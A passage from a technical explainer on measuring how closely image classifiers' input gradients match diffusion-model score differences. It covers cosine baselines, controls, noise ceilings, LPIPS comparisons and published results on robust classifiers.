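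Differentiating the whole function also accounts for the classifier's input normalisation. If the gradient is taken with respect to the normalised input instead, each colour channel must be divided by its standard deviation. The usual values for CIFAR-10 are nearly equal, at about 0.25, 0.24 and 0.26, so skipping the division hardly changes the cosine. Mismatched channel order causes a larger error, for example when one program stores the channels as red, green, blue and the other as blue, green, red.

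Resolution matters more. If the classifier takes 224-by-224 images and the diffusion model 64-by-64 ones, the function in step 1 should enlarge the small image before classifying it. If the gradient is instead taken at full size and the score difference enlarged to match, any fine detail in the gradient lowers the cosine, because the enlarged score difference has none. If three quarters of the gradient's squared length is fine detail, the cosine can't exceed 0.5. However, enlarging the image gives the classifier blurry input, so the results should include its accuracy on the enlarged images.

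Library functions for cosine similarity can also distort the result. Ganz and colleagues avoided dividing by zero by replacing the denominator with a small constant ε whenever the product of the two vectors' lengths fell below ε. This is sensible in training, but in an evaluation it shrinks the cosines of confident classifiers, whose log-probability gradients are very short. With lengths of 10⁻⁹ and 5 and an ε of 10⁻⁸, the function returns half the true cosine. Scaling both vectors to length 1 first avoids this.

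For a test set, one computes a cosine for each image and then summarises the cosines. Joining all the gradients into one vector would give most of the weight to the images with the largest gradients. A mean cosine of 0.2 could come from values near 0.2 everywhere or from a mixture of 0.6 and −0.2. The 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles and the share of negative values distinguish these cases.

The mean cosine depends on the choice of images and on the random seed used to train the classifier. Suppose the cosines vary between images with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the means of ten networks trained with different seeds vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. With 10,000 images, the 95% interval is ±0.002 for a single network's mean and ±0.014 for the average over seeds. More images would barely narrow the interval for the seed average. A claim about a training method should therefore use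 an interval calculated from the seed means.

Srinivas and colleagues plotted the mean, lowest and highest values over ten seeds. An eleventh seed would have a 9/11 chance (about 82%) of falling between those extremes, so the range shows how much individual networks vary, not how precisely the mean is known. Errors in the single diffusion model affect the results for every classifier, and adding images or seeds does not reduce them. Repeating the comparison with a second diffusion model shows whether the ranking of classifiers depends on these errors.

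### What counts as large

If the score difference is exact, a short step in any direction changes the true log probability of the class by the length of the step, times the length of the score difference, times the cosine of the angle between the step and the score difference. A short step along a gradient with a cosine of 0.30 therefore increases the log probability by 30% as much as the best step of the same length.

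A high cosine does not rule out local errors. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.99 are 0.14 apart. In 3,072 dimensions the size of a typical entry is only 0.018, so the whole difference could be one pixel value that is wrong by eight times that.

Two random directions in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. According to *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010), which traces the result to Borel, the angle's deviation from a right angle in radians, multiplied by the square root of the number of dimensions, approaches a standard normal distribution as the number of dimensions grows. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of 0.018 for a 32-by-32 colour image (3,072 dimensions) and 0.0026 for a 224-by-224 one (150,528 dimensions).

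Almost any comparison will exceed the random baseline. The mean of random cosines over 10,000 small images would have a standard deviation of 0.00018, so a mean of 0.01 would be more than 50 standard deviations above zero. But with a cosine of 0.01, a small step along the classifier gradient would raise the log-density only 1% as much as an equally long step along the score.

The baseline also fails for smoothed vectors. In *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) used classifiers to guide a diffusion model and measured the cosine between the classifier's gradients at successive steps. When the classifier was trained only on clean images, successive gradients were nearly perpendicular, so the researchers inferred that the gradients were almost random for most of the process. They then smoothed the gradients over time with Adam, an optimisation method that uses running averages.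 The similarity seemed to improve, but only 15.63% of the generated images belonged to the requested class, the same as without smoothing.

This can happen because the running average keeps 90% of its previous value at each step and adds 10% of the new gradient. Successive averages of random vectors therefore have a cosine of about 0.9, leaving aside Adam's rescaling of individual pixel values.

Smoothness across the image has a similar effect, even without deliberate smoothing. Neighbouring pixels in gradients and scores often have similar values, and the three colour channels tend to vary together, so the vectors have far fewer independent components than entries. Suppose two unrelated grey images of 32 by 32 pixels have random patterns but the frequency content of photographs, with power falling as the square of the frequency. The cosine between them has a standard deviation of about 0.11,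 roughly three and a half times the 0.031 for fully random grey images of that size (1,024 dimensions). Gradients and score differences have different spectra from photographs, so their standard deviation has to be estimated from the vectors themselves.

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they compare brain maps. *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation* explains that similarity between neighbouring regions reduces the true degrees of freedom and amplifies spurious associations. The remedy is to compare a map with random maps that are equally smooth. *Regional patterns of human cortex development correlate with underlying neurobiology* does this because ordinary p-values depend on the maps' smoothness and on how finely one divides the brain.

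### Controls

For images, one can make a random vector with the same frequency spectrum as the reference. The Fourier transform splits each colour channel of the reference into waves of different frequencies. Shifting each wave by a random amount, equal across the three channels, and then transforming back gives a vector with the same smoothness and colour correlations as the reference but a random pattern. Comparing the classifier gradient with a few hundred such vectors shows how large a cosine can arise from smoothness and colour alone.

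These vectors don't reproduce a shared emphasis on the centre of the image, where the object usually is. The reference of a different image with the same target class includes this emphasis, along with whatever all references for the class have in common, such as a blue background for ships.

A good classifier's gradient can also have a high cosine with another image's reference. For the two Gaussian classes in the earlier sections, the score difference points in the same direction for every image, so a perfect classifier has a cosine of 1 with every image's reference. The control measures how much of the agreement is specific to the image. A simpler control compares the gradient with the mean image of the target class minus the mean of all images, which is what the score difference becomes at very high noise. If the gradient is as similar to this vector as to the score difference, the comparison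 didn't need a diffusion model.

The third control keeps the image and changes the class, for example by comparing the gradient for "deer" with the score difference for "truck". The expected cosine isn't zero, because the score differences for the two classes share a term. For a photograph that is certainly a horse, they are roughly the deer score minus the horse score and the truck score minus the horse score. If the three class-conditional scores are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine between the two differences is 0.5. Even a perfect classifier's gradient would then have a cosine of 0.5 with the wrong reference.

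A more informative measure is how often the gradient is closest to the reference for the right target class. A CIFAR-10 image has nine possible targets, the classes other than its own, so guessing would succeed one time in nine. With two classes this comparison is useless, because the wrong reference is the right one reversed.

### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect classifier would not reach a cosine of 1 with an estimated reference, because the estimate contains errors. The highest cosine it could reach is the noise ceiling. By the previous section's rule, if two diffusion models have independent and equal errors, their agreement is the square of each one's cosine with the truth, so the noise ceiling is the square root of their agreement.

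To derive the rule, let t be the true score difference, and let a = t + e₁ and b = t + e₂ be the two estimates. Suppose the errors have equal length and are perpendicular to each other and to t, which is nearly true of unrelated vectors in many dimensions. Then a·b = ‖t‖², and both estimates have the squared length ‖t‖² + ‖e‖². The cosine between them is

c = ‖t‖² / (‖t‖² + ‖e‖²)

while the cosine between either estimate and the truth is

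‖t‖² / (‖t‖ √(‖t‖² + ‖e‖²)) = √c

A perfect classifier's gradient points along t, so its cosine with the reference a can be at most √c. If a classifier's gradient g is unrelated to the errors in a, then g·a = g·t. The errors still make a longer, so the observed cosine is √c times the true one, and dividing by √c recovers the true cosine.

The lowest agreement Pavlova and Wei measured between face models was 0.55. This would give a ceiling of 0.74, so an observed cosine of 0.30 would correspond to 0.30/0.74 ≈ 0.40. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic, because the 0.55 is for single scores. A real correction needs the agreement between score differences, computed on the same images, at the same σ and with the same averaging over noised copies as the comparison.

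If one model is more accurate than the other, the equal-error assumption fails, but the true cosine is still

√( cos(g, a) × cos(g, b) / cos(a, b) )

With observed cosines of 0.30 and 0.24 and an agreement of 0.5, the corrected cosine is 0.38. *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses* applies much the same correction to recordings of neurons. It averages the odd and even repetitions of a stimulus separately, correlates the model's prediction with both averages, and corrects for the correlation between the averages.

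A second model can also improve the reference. Scaling the two estimates to the same length and averaging them halves the squared error and raises the ceiling from √c to √(2c/(1 + c)). For c = 0.55, the ceiling rises from 0.74 to 0.84.

Corrected values become unstable when the agreement is low. In *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models*, predictions exceeded the ceiling in 176 of 1,012 cases, and the five people with the least repeatable brain scans accounted for 42% of these. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* never divides by a ceiling below 0.3, because some corrected correlations would otherwise exceed 1. For single images, the agreement can be negative, so it has no real square root. It is safer to average the observed cosines and the agreements over the test set, then divide once.

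One could also correct for variation between classifiers trained with different seeds, much as *From sound to source* corrects for the reliability of both the brain responses and the model's predictions. If the gradients of two seeds have a cosine of 0.25, dividing by another √0.25 = 0.5 turns 0.40 into 0.81. This estimates how close the part of the gradient shared by all seeds is to the truth. The figure does not apply to a single trained network, because its gradient also includes a seed-specific part.

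### Errors that both models share

The correction assumes that whatever two diffusion models have in common is true. If both models share a bias, the correction counts it as part of t. Their agreement then stays high, and the estimated ceiling is too high.

*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) identifies a bias of this kind in denoisers that can only apply a linear function to the image. Averaged over possible training sets, such a denoiser behaves like an ideal linear one at a higher noise level. It shrinks directions with little variance too strongly, suppressing real detail as if it were noise. The effect is largest at low noise and with few training images, and it doesn't depend on which images are in the training set. Wang and colleagues confirmed the same excess shrinkage qualitatively in two kinds of deep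 network.

For the two Gaussian classes, suppose this bias gives denoisers trained at σ = 0.1 an effective noise level of 0.3. If that were their only error, two such denoisers would agree perfectly and the calculated ceiling would be 1. But the exact directions at σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.3 have a cosine of 0.85, so a classifier with the correct gradient at σ = 0.1 could reach only 0.85. The cosine for the classifier that uses only the first pixel would rise from 0.19 to 0.68. The bias therefore favours classifiers that ignore fine detail, as robust classifiers may.

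High agreement between models may also reflect a shared mean and covariance in their training images more than accurate fine structure. Wang and colleagues trained networks on two separate sets of 30,000 face photographs and found that the networks generated similar images. A linear model that used only the mean and covariance of the images predicted much of this similarity. When they divided the photographs so that the two sets had different means or variances, the networks agreed much less.

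The correction also fails if the classifier's gradient is related to the reference's errors. *Current approaches for the fitting and refinement of atomic models* describes the same problem in microscopy, where an atomic model fitted to a noisy map is partly fitted to the noise. A classifier trained to match one diffusion model should therefore be compared with a second diffusion model, preferably one trained on different images.

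### Cosine against LPIPS

Srinivas and colleagues measured similarity with LPIPS, which *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced and calibrated on a large set of human judgements about which images look alike. They plotted 1 − LPIPS, so higher values mean greater similarity.

Nobody calibrated LPIPS for gradient maps. Gradient values can be tiny and of either sign, so they have to be converted into pixel values first, and the LPIPS result depends on the conversion. Stretching each map so that its lowest value becomes black and its highest white lets a single extreme pixel turn the rest grey. Taking absolute values discards their signs. Srinivas and colleagues don't say how they rescaled the gradients. Cosine similarity doesn't need this conversion, because multiplying a vector by a positive constant doesn't change it.

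The measures also differ in how sensitive they are to small shifts. If a gradient consists of stripes one pixel wide that alternate in sign, moving it sideways by one pixel changes its cosine with the original from 1 to −1. LPIPS is less sensitive to shifts. In *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020), the measures were tested on predicting whether people notice a difference between images. Shifting images by two pixels lowered the score of an older measure that compares corresponding positions by about 18 points, and the scores of two versions of LPIPS by about 7 and 3 points. Still, *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) gives an example in which a one-pixel shift reversed LPIPS's result but changed none of the participants' answers.

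Tolerance to shifts is desirable for photographs, because a shifted photograph shows the same thing. A shifted gradient would change the wrong pixels.

The two measures can disagree even on a row of eight pixels. Suppose the reference is (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0), a single bright-to-dark edge. A simplified version of an image network's first layers subtracts from each pixel its right-hand neighbour (the last pixel's neighbour is the first), replaces negative results with zero, and keeps the highest value in each half of the row. The reference's features are therefore (2, 0), and the distance between two rows is the distance between their features.

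| Gradient | Cosine with the reference | Features | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge shifted by one pixel: (0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0) | −0.5 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Reference reversed: (0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Stripes: (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.5 | (2, 2) | 2 |

The stripes have the best cosine and the worst feature distance. By feature distance, even a gradient that points in exactly the wrong direction scores better than the stripes. Real LPIPS uses many more features, so its distances for the first two gradients would be larger, but it also has no value that means "opposite".

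LPIPS therefore suits claims about how gradients look, while cosine suits claims about whether they raise the true class probability. LPIPS needs the same controls because it has no natural value for unrelated gradient maps. The LPIPS distance to another image's score can serve as a baseline.

### Separate frequency bands and the tangent space

A single cosine does not show where two vectors agree. To compare them at each scale, one can take the Fourier transform of both, group the frequencies into bands from coarse to fine, and compute a cosine within each band. Microscopists compare two independent reconstructions of a molecule this way and call the result the Fourier shell correlation, as *Deep generative modeling for volume reconstruction in cryo-electron microscopy* describes.

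The overall cosine is a weighted sum of the band cosines, where each band's weight is √(share of the gradient's squared length × share of the reference's squared length). Suppose a classifier gradient has 90% of its squared length in the coarse band and the reference has 90% in the fine band. Both weights are then √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. If the cosine is 0.6 in each band, the overall cosine is only 0.36, although the patterns match fairly well at both scales. This may matter for robust classifiers, since *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that an adversarially trained classifier's sensitivity is concentrated at low frequencies.

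Each band needs its own chance level and ceiling. The coarsest band of a 32-by-32 colour image, including the mean, has about 27 numbers, so the cosine between random vectors in that band has a standard deviation of about 0.19. The ceiling depends on how well two diffusion models agree within the band. Wang and colleagues found that denoisers differ mostly in coarse detail at high noise and in fine detail at low noise, so a low-noise reference may be usable only in its coarser bands.

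Microscopists usually don't trust frequency bands where two reconstructions have a correlation below 0.143. At that threshold, their average has a cosine of 0.5 with the truth, by the formula for averaging two estimates. The same threshold would be lenient for a reference direction.

Another option is to compare only the parts of the two vectors that lie along the estimated data manifold. Srinivas and colleagues estimated their 128-dimensional tangent spaces with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it. They used these spaces to test robustness, but one can also project the gradient and the reference onto them before computing the cosine. This removes the component pointing towards the manifold, which dominates a single score at low noise.

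Projecting to 128 dimensions raises the chance level to about 0.088, and chance alignment can easily be mistaken for a finding. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), for example, measured the alignment between a subspace of natural images and subspaces derived from classifiers. The alignment rose almost linearly as the classifier subspaces grew, but random subspaces showed the same rise, and even the most robust classifiers were only slightly above chance.

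The projected cosine should be reported with the share of each vector's squared length that the projection keeps. A random vector keeps about 4% (128/3,072). If the gradient keeps little more than that, the cosine describes only a very small part of the gradient. Autoencoders also tend to produce blurry images, so the estimated tangent space may contain mostly coarse patterns. Repeating the projection with the 128 coarsest patterns shows whether the result depends on the manifold or only on blurring.

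### Symptoms and checks

Many set-up problems affect all classifiers alike, so it helps to include one classifier with a predictable result. A network trained on noised images at the reference's own σ should have a clearly positive cosine at noised copies.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero for every classifier, including the noise-trained one | Different channel order, image flipped in one program, wrong label numbering, or a reference that is mostly error | View both vectors as pictures; compute the agreement between two diffusion models |
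| Negative for every classifier | Gradient of the loss instead of the log odds, or a model that outputs the noise, whose sign is opposite to the score's | Step along each vector and see whether the class becomes more probable |
| Rises with σ for every classifier | Smaller errors in the reference, or a coarser reference that any classifier matches | Divide by the ceiling at each σ; if the curve still rises, repeat the controls at each σ |
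| Equally high with another image's reference | A pattern common to the whole class, or shared smoothness | Compare with random vectors of the same spectrum |
| Equally high for right and wrong classes | Single scores used instead of score differences, or a diffusion model that barely uses the label | Count how often the right class's reference is closest; classify images with the diffusion model |
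| Near zero only for confidently classified images | True class as the target, rounding, or the constant ε | Use wrong-class targets and log odds in 64-bit arithmetic |
| Above 1 after correction | Agreement estimated from too few images, or a classifier that shares the reference's errors | Add images; use a diffusion model trained on different data |
| High by LPIPS, near zero by cosine | Small shifts, wrong signs, or the conversion to pixel values | Reverse the gradient and see whether LPIPS changes; compute band cosines |
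| Ranking changes with the diffusion model | Differences between classifiers that are smaller than the reference's errors | Average several references and report the ranking for each |

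## What comparisons of robust and standard classifiers have found

In the most direct published comparison, Srinivas and colleagues used LPIPS to measure how closely the gradients of more and less robust classifiers resemble diffusion scores. As of 2026, nobody seems to have published the cosine similarity between a classifier's input gradient and the score difference on photographs. The nearest substitutes measure how steady a classifier's gradients are while it guides a diffusion model, or how large its gradient errors are on artificial data with known exact gradients.

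### Similarity to the score rises and then falls

For CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks, a standard 18-layer design, with three main methods:

- Gradient-norm regularisation adds λ‖∇f‖² to the loss, where ‖∇f‖ is the length of the input gradient and λ is a constant.
- Randomized smoothing, in their version, trains the network on images with added Gaussian noise.
- Adversarial training uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the image back whenever it strays beyond a set distance ε from the original. The network then trains on the altered image.

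A larger λ, more noise or a larger ε makes the network more robust. They varied these settings from values that had almost no effect to values that were far too large, and used ten random seeds.

They also trained ResNet-18 networks adversarially on ImageNet-64 and took adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks for full-sized ImageNet photographs from a public collection.

On CIFAR-10, the similarity between gradient and score rose gradually with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell, with all three methods. The most robust networks also lost much of their accuracy. The pattern was the same on ImageNet-64. On full-sized ImageNet, the similarity only rose, but the public collection contained no networks robust enough to show a decline. The results are published as curves without tables of values, so the size of the effect is less well documented than the pattern.

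Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three regimes of robustness. Weakly robust networks are accurate but have grainy gradients. "Bayes-aligned" networks are accurate and have gradients that resemble the score. Excessively robust networks are inaccurate, and their gradients no longer resemble the score.

The name of the middle regime overstates what the researchers measured, because the score is, as they concede, only a proxy for the Bayes-optimal gradient. In the two-pixel example, even a perfect classifier's gradient could point away from a single score.

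### Robustness off the data manifold

Srinivas and colleagues explain the pattern with off-manifold robustness. A classifier is off-manifold robust if its output changes less when a perturbation leaves the data manifold than when it stays on the manifold.

For small perturbations, this is a statement about the input gradient. Split the gradient g into a part g_on in the tangent space and a part g_off perpendicular to it. A small perturbation u changes the output by about g·u. If u is Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in every direction, the average squared change is s²‖g‖². If one keeps only the part of the noise that leaves the manifold, it is s²‖g_off‖². The ratio is

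ρ = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

which is also the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. If g_on has length 3 and g_off has length 1, then ρ is 1/10. A classifier that ignores off-manifold noise completely has ρ = 0, and its gradient lies entirely in the tangent space. For larger perturbations, the argument also needs the manifold to be fairly flat.

The reason robust training has this effect is less obvious, since the usual penalties treat all directions alike. The gradient-norm penalty, for example, is λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖². But a classifier has to respond to some changes along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so shrinking g_on eventually raises the classification loss. Shrinking g_off does not raise this loss, because there are no training images off the manifold.

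For a linear model f(x) = w·x with squared error and weight decay, the input gradient is w, and the best w is a weighted sum of the training images. If the images lie in a flat subspace, the gradient must therefore lie in it too. Srinivas and colleagues have no such proof for deep networks and list this as a limitation.

Their argument predicts that as robust training gets stronger, it first reduces the classifier's sensitivity off the manifold, and only later reduces sensitivity along it, which lowers accuracy. To test this on CIFAR-10, they projected random noise onto either the autoencoder's 128-dimensional tangent spaces or the perpendicular directions, and measured how much the classifier's outputs changed.

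With little or no robust training, the outputs changed more under off-manifold perturbations than under on-manifold ones. Stronger robust training steadily reduced the off-manifold change, while the on-manifold change stayed roughly constant. The on-manifold change fell only at high robustness, and accuracy fell with it. All three training methods followed this order, as predicted.

However, a classifier can be less sensitive off the manifold than on it and still have a gradient that lies almost entirely off it. Random perturbations of equal length are spread over 128 dimensions on the manifold and 2,944 off it, so their average squared effects are proportional to ‖g_on‖²/128 and ‖g_off‖²/2,944. The two effects are equal when 4% of the gradient's squared length is in the tangent space, the same share as for a random vector. For that share to reach half, the on-manifold change must be about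 √23 ≈ 4.8 times the off-manifold change. The crossing of the two curves therefore shows that robust training moves the gradient towards the manifold, but not that the gradient ends up mostly on it.

In a second experiment, Srinivas and colleagues created images with known irrelevant content by placing the letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit. They then added noise to either the letter or the digit. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the ratio between the two was much larger for an adversarially trained network. Smoother gradients alone wouldn't explain this, because the letter and the digits have strokes of similar fineness. This is good evidence that robust training can reduce sensitivity to irrelevant content, although in a very simple setting where that content is always the same letter.

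### Smoothness as a rival explanation

For CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues used the score of a heavily blurred distribution. Their σ = 0.5 equals 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so the noise added to an image has a length of about 13.9, roughly 28 times the common adversarial radius of 0.5. This score might resemble the gradients of any smooth classifier, regardless of what the classifier has learned about the images.

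The problem is smaller than the factor of 28 suggests, because the noise is spread over 3,072 dimensions. Its standard deviation along any single direction is 0.25, half the adversarial radius. A more useful question is which patterns remain in the reference.

Suppose the images follow a Gaussian distribution, and consider a pattern, such as a wave of a certain width, whose strength varies between images with standard deviation s. At a clean image, where Srinivas and colleagues probably computed the score, its component along this pattern has a typical size of

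s / (s² + σ²)

This is largest when s = σ. With σ = 0.5, it is 1.0 for a pattern with s = 0.5, but only about 0.2 for s = 5 or s = 0.05. In photographs, coarse patterns vary much more than fine ones. The reference is therefore weaker for broad shading and the finest texture than for patterns in between, such as outlines. The choice of σ determines which patterns are strongest.

A match in scale could make similarity rise and then fall even if the classifier's gradients had nothing to do with class probabilities. A standard network's gradients are finer than the reference. As robustness increases, they become coarser, match the reference's scale for a while, and then become too coarse. The fall in similarity at excessive robustness rules out the idea that LPIPS simply rewards the smoothest gradient, but it doesn't rule out this explanation.

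The measure of off-manifold robustness may have the same problem. If the autoencoder's tangent spaces contain mostly coarse patterns, as its tendency to blur suggests, off-manifold noise is mostly fine-grained. The correlation between off-manifold robustness and similarity to the score could therefore be partly a correlation between two measures of smoothness. Repeating the experiment with the 128 coarsest patterns would test this.

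Srinivas and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with an explicit smoothness penalty, equal to λ times the average of ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖² over random noise n. At moderate penalty strengths, these networks also had gradients that looked meaningful. This result doesn't distinguish between the explanations. Srinivas and colleagues say that a smoothness penalty combined with training on labels should move the gradient towards the manifold, but a measure that merely favoured gradients of a certain smoothness would be expected to give the same result.

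A class-conditional diffusion model gave the same pattern on CIFAR-10, but this adds little, because class-conditional and unconditional scores both contain the outlines and background of the same photograph. A gradient that looks like one will usually look like the other.

Work on another kind of robust training further complicates the interpretation. In *TASER*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) argue that the score is mostly perpendicular to the manifold when density changes faster across the manifold than along it. They therefore treat the score as a direction to which a classifier should not respond strongly. The simpler version, TASERLight, penalises the variance of s·∇f across images, where s is the score and ∇f is the gradient of a classifier output. The full version adds the sum of the output's second derivatives to this product.

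On a regression problem with noisy points near a 39-dimensional sphere, where the exact score is known, TASERLight reduced the average length of the gradient's component perpendicular to the sphere from 0.827 to 0.055. The average length of the component along the sphere hardly changed, from 6.217 to 6.117. On CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions, the full method raised accuracy from 73.4% to 81.8%.

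One group found that robust gradients resemble the score, and another made classifiers more robust by limiting how they respond along it. The two results are compatible because the penalty limits variation in the response but allows a constant one, and because robustness to corruptions isn't the same as adversarial robustness. LPIPS also doesn't measure direction, so a gradient can resemble the score by that measure and still be perpendicular to it. Computing s·∇f for the networks of Srinivas and colleagues would show whether their gradients are perpendicular to the score.

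### Controls that could separate the explanations

As a control, Kozyra and Reinert rotated the estimated scores without changing their lengths and retrained the networks on MNIST. Accuracy on corrupted digits fell from 86.4% to between 82.6% and 83.5%. Networks without the penalty averaged 78.8%, so about half of the penalty's improvement remained. Changing the noise level of the score instead gave accuracies between 79.3% and 84.8%. These tests used one seed each, but they suggest that both the direction of the score and its noise level matter.

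In a comparison of gradients, one can alter either the reference or the classifier:

| Control | Expected result if smoothness explains the similarity | Expected result if the gradients agree with the data distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Blur a standard classifier's gradients until they have the same frequency spectrum as a robust classifier's | They become as similar to the reference as the robust gradients | They remain less similar |
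| Replace the score with an edge map, made by subtracting the photograph from a blurred copy of itself | Robust gradients match the edge map as well as the score | They match the score better |
| Train an equally robust classifier for an unrelated label, such as which half of the photograph is brighter | Its gradients match the score difference for "horse" as well as those of the object classifier | They match it much less well |

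The blurring control needs the least compute because it requires no new training. It should use cosine similarity as well as LPIPS, since blurring can make a gradient look better without improving its direction.

Varying σ would also help show whether the peak reflects genuine agreement or only a match in scale, but it would not settle the question. If the peak is a match in scale, it should move towards less robust classifiers as σ falls. Genuine agreement could also move the peak, because the ideal classifier of noised images becomes less smooth at lower noise.

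The digits with the added letter would allow a more specific test of whether robust gradients reflect the general appearance of the images or what distinguishes the classes. The letter is independent of the digit's label, so it appears in both single scores but largely cancels in the score difference. Robust gradients should therefore match a single score better if they reflect general appearance, and the score difference better if they reflect what distinguishes the classes. Srinivas and colleagues measured only noise sensitivity on these images, so this comparison remains to be made.

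### How steady gradients are during image generation

In *GradCheck*, Vaeth and colleagues compared a standard classifier with a "robust" one, meaning one trained on noised images rather than adversarially. They created 64-by-64-pixel images, each showing one of four kinds of sports ball at a random position, size and angle on a white background. An unconditional diffusion model then generated images while one of the two classifiers guided it towards "baseball".

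Both classifiers used the same MobileNet design and reached about 99% accuracy on clean images. On noised images, the standard classifier's accuracy fell to 26.7%, hardly better than guessing, while the noise-trained classifier's fell to 64.1%.

The cosine similarity between successive guidance vectors was high and fairly constant for the noise-trained classifier, but near zero for the standard one. The researchers then tried one-step denoising, in which they gave the classifier the denoiser's estimate of the clean image and differentiated through both networks. They also tried smoothing with Adam. The table gives the percentage of 64 generated images that the guiding classifier labelled as baseballs, followed by the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better).

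| Modification | Noise-trained classifier | Standard classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9%, 26.6 | 15.6%, 126.5 |
| One-step denoising | 81.3%, 38.1 | 39.1%, 103.3 |
| Adam | 92.2%, 26.6 | 15.6%, 127.5 |
| Both | 78.1%, 34.5 | 85.9%, 24.3 |

With both modifications, the standard classifier guided the model almost as well as the noise-trained classifier did without them. This suggests that much of the standard classifier's difficulty comes from noisy inputs, which is a reason to compute a standard classifier's gradient at the clean image when comparing it with a score.

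But the cosine between steps doesn't measure whether a gradient is right. With both modifications, the noise-trained classifier's guidance became even steadier, yet the percentage of baseballs dropped by 19 points. In the two-pixel example, the classifier that uses only the first pixel has a gradient along (1, 0) everywhere, so the cosine between its successive gradients is always 1, but its cosine with the optimal gradient for clean images is 0.10.

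There is also no reason to expect the correct direction to stay constant as the image changes. Measuring how much a class-conditional diffusion model's score difference changes direction between steps would have provided a reference. The other results are also rough, because each setting produced only 64 images and the classifier that guided generation was also used to measure success.

In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) extended the work to CelebA photographs and classifiers of the attribute "female". They added the same noise to a photograph at the slightly different strengths of two neighbouring timesteps, then divided the distance between the gradients at the two noisy images by the distance between the images. A low value means the gradient changes slowly.

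The standard classifier's accuracy fell to chance within the first 100 of the 400 timesteps. One-step denoising kept its accuracy high and made its gradients much steadier, but not as steady as the noise-trained classifier's. Adding a running average that keeps 99% of its previous value at each step made the gradients about as steady as the noise-trained classifier's over roughly the first 200 timesteps.

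As with Adam, equally steady gradients can point in different directions. This measure also depends on gradient length, so halving all of a classifier's logits would halve the measure without changing any gradient's direction.

Sahu and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison of smoothness on MNIST. They trained two classifiers that had the same layers but different activation functions (the non-linear functions between layers) on noised digits. One used the smooth functions GELU and tanh, and the other used ReLU and Hardtanh, whose slopes jump at certain points. The two had almost the same accuracy (86.7% and 86.1%) and cross-entropy loss (0.4013 and 0.4018).

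The smooth classifier had shorter gradients and smaller second derivatives. When it guided the diffusion model, an independent classifier trained on clean digits recognised the intended digit in more of the generated images. Differences in accuracy can hardly explain this result. It supports the view that smoother classifiers can have more useful gradients, but the researchers didn't measure how close those gradients were to the exact ones.

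### Comparisons with exact gradients

In *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation*, Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured the distance between a classifier's gradient and the exact gradient of the log class probability. They used two classes of points that form interlocking crescents in a plane.

For a classifier trained on noised points with cross-entropy alone, the average distance between its gradient and the exact gradient was 0.190 for one class and 0.181 for the other. For a classifier also trained to match the exact gradient, through an indirect objective that uses an estimated score, the distance was 0.052 for both classes.

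Longer training with cross-entropy alone improved the classifier's probabilities but made its gradients less accurate. Over five runs, the cross-entropy fell steadily while the error relative to the exact gradients rose. If the same happens with photographs, the more accurate of two checkpoints of one network could have gradients less similar to the score difference, so a comparison should report how long each classifier trained.

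These distances can't be converted into cosine similarities, because the paper doesn't give the lengths of the exact gradients. Multiplying the classifier's gradients by a constant, a common practice in guidance, increased the average distance to 2.73 and 2.62 but would leave the cosine similarity unchanged. The averages also weight all parts of the plotted region equally, including places with few training points, where cross-entropy does little to constrain the classifier. The error near the data may therefore be smaller.

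Sahu and colleagues examined the effect of smoothness using their earlier example, in which the class probabilities have ripples of frequency n. They compared ripple heights of 1/n², 1/n, 1/√n and 1/n^(1/4) at equal Kullback–Leibler divergence, so that the classifiers' probabilities were equally good overall. A ripple's steepness is proportional to its height times n, so the 1/n² ripples flatten out as n grows. These ripples gave the smallest gradient error, and the two tallest kinds gave much larger errors.

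Smoothness can therefore bring a classifier's gradient closer to the exact gradient, and removing all of its effect from a comparison would remove some real improvement. Flattening the ripples in this example can only help because they are pure error, but robust training on photographs may also flatten real detail that distinguishes the classes.

They also tested classifiers without artificial ripples, on two Gaussian classes in 50 dimensions. They fitted a mixture of two Gaussians to between 200 and 5,000 training points and derived the class probabilities from it. Both the divergence and the gradient error fell as the number of points increased. This setup favours judging gradients by accuracy, because the fitted model has the same form as the true distribution and can't contain ripples.

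The missing cosine similarity could be measured on photographs without a new diffusion model. Srinivas and colleagues used two public CIFAR-10 diffusion models, and the difference between those models' scores could serve as the reference if it passes an accuracy check. One could then compare it with the log-odds gradients of the group's weakly, moderately and excessively robust networks.

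## Training classifiers to match the score difference

If the score difference is a good direction for a classifier's gradient, a classifier trained to match it should behave better in some way that doesn't involve the diffusion model. Ganz and colleagues trained classifiers this way and tested their robustness to adversarial attacks. The classifiers became much more robust, but so did classifiers trained to match far cruder directions, so the result is only limited evidence that the score difference is a good reference.

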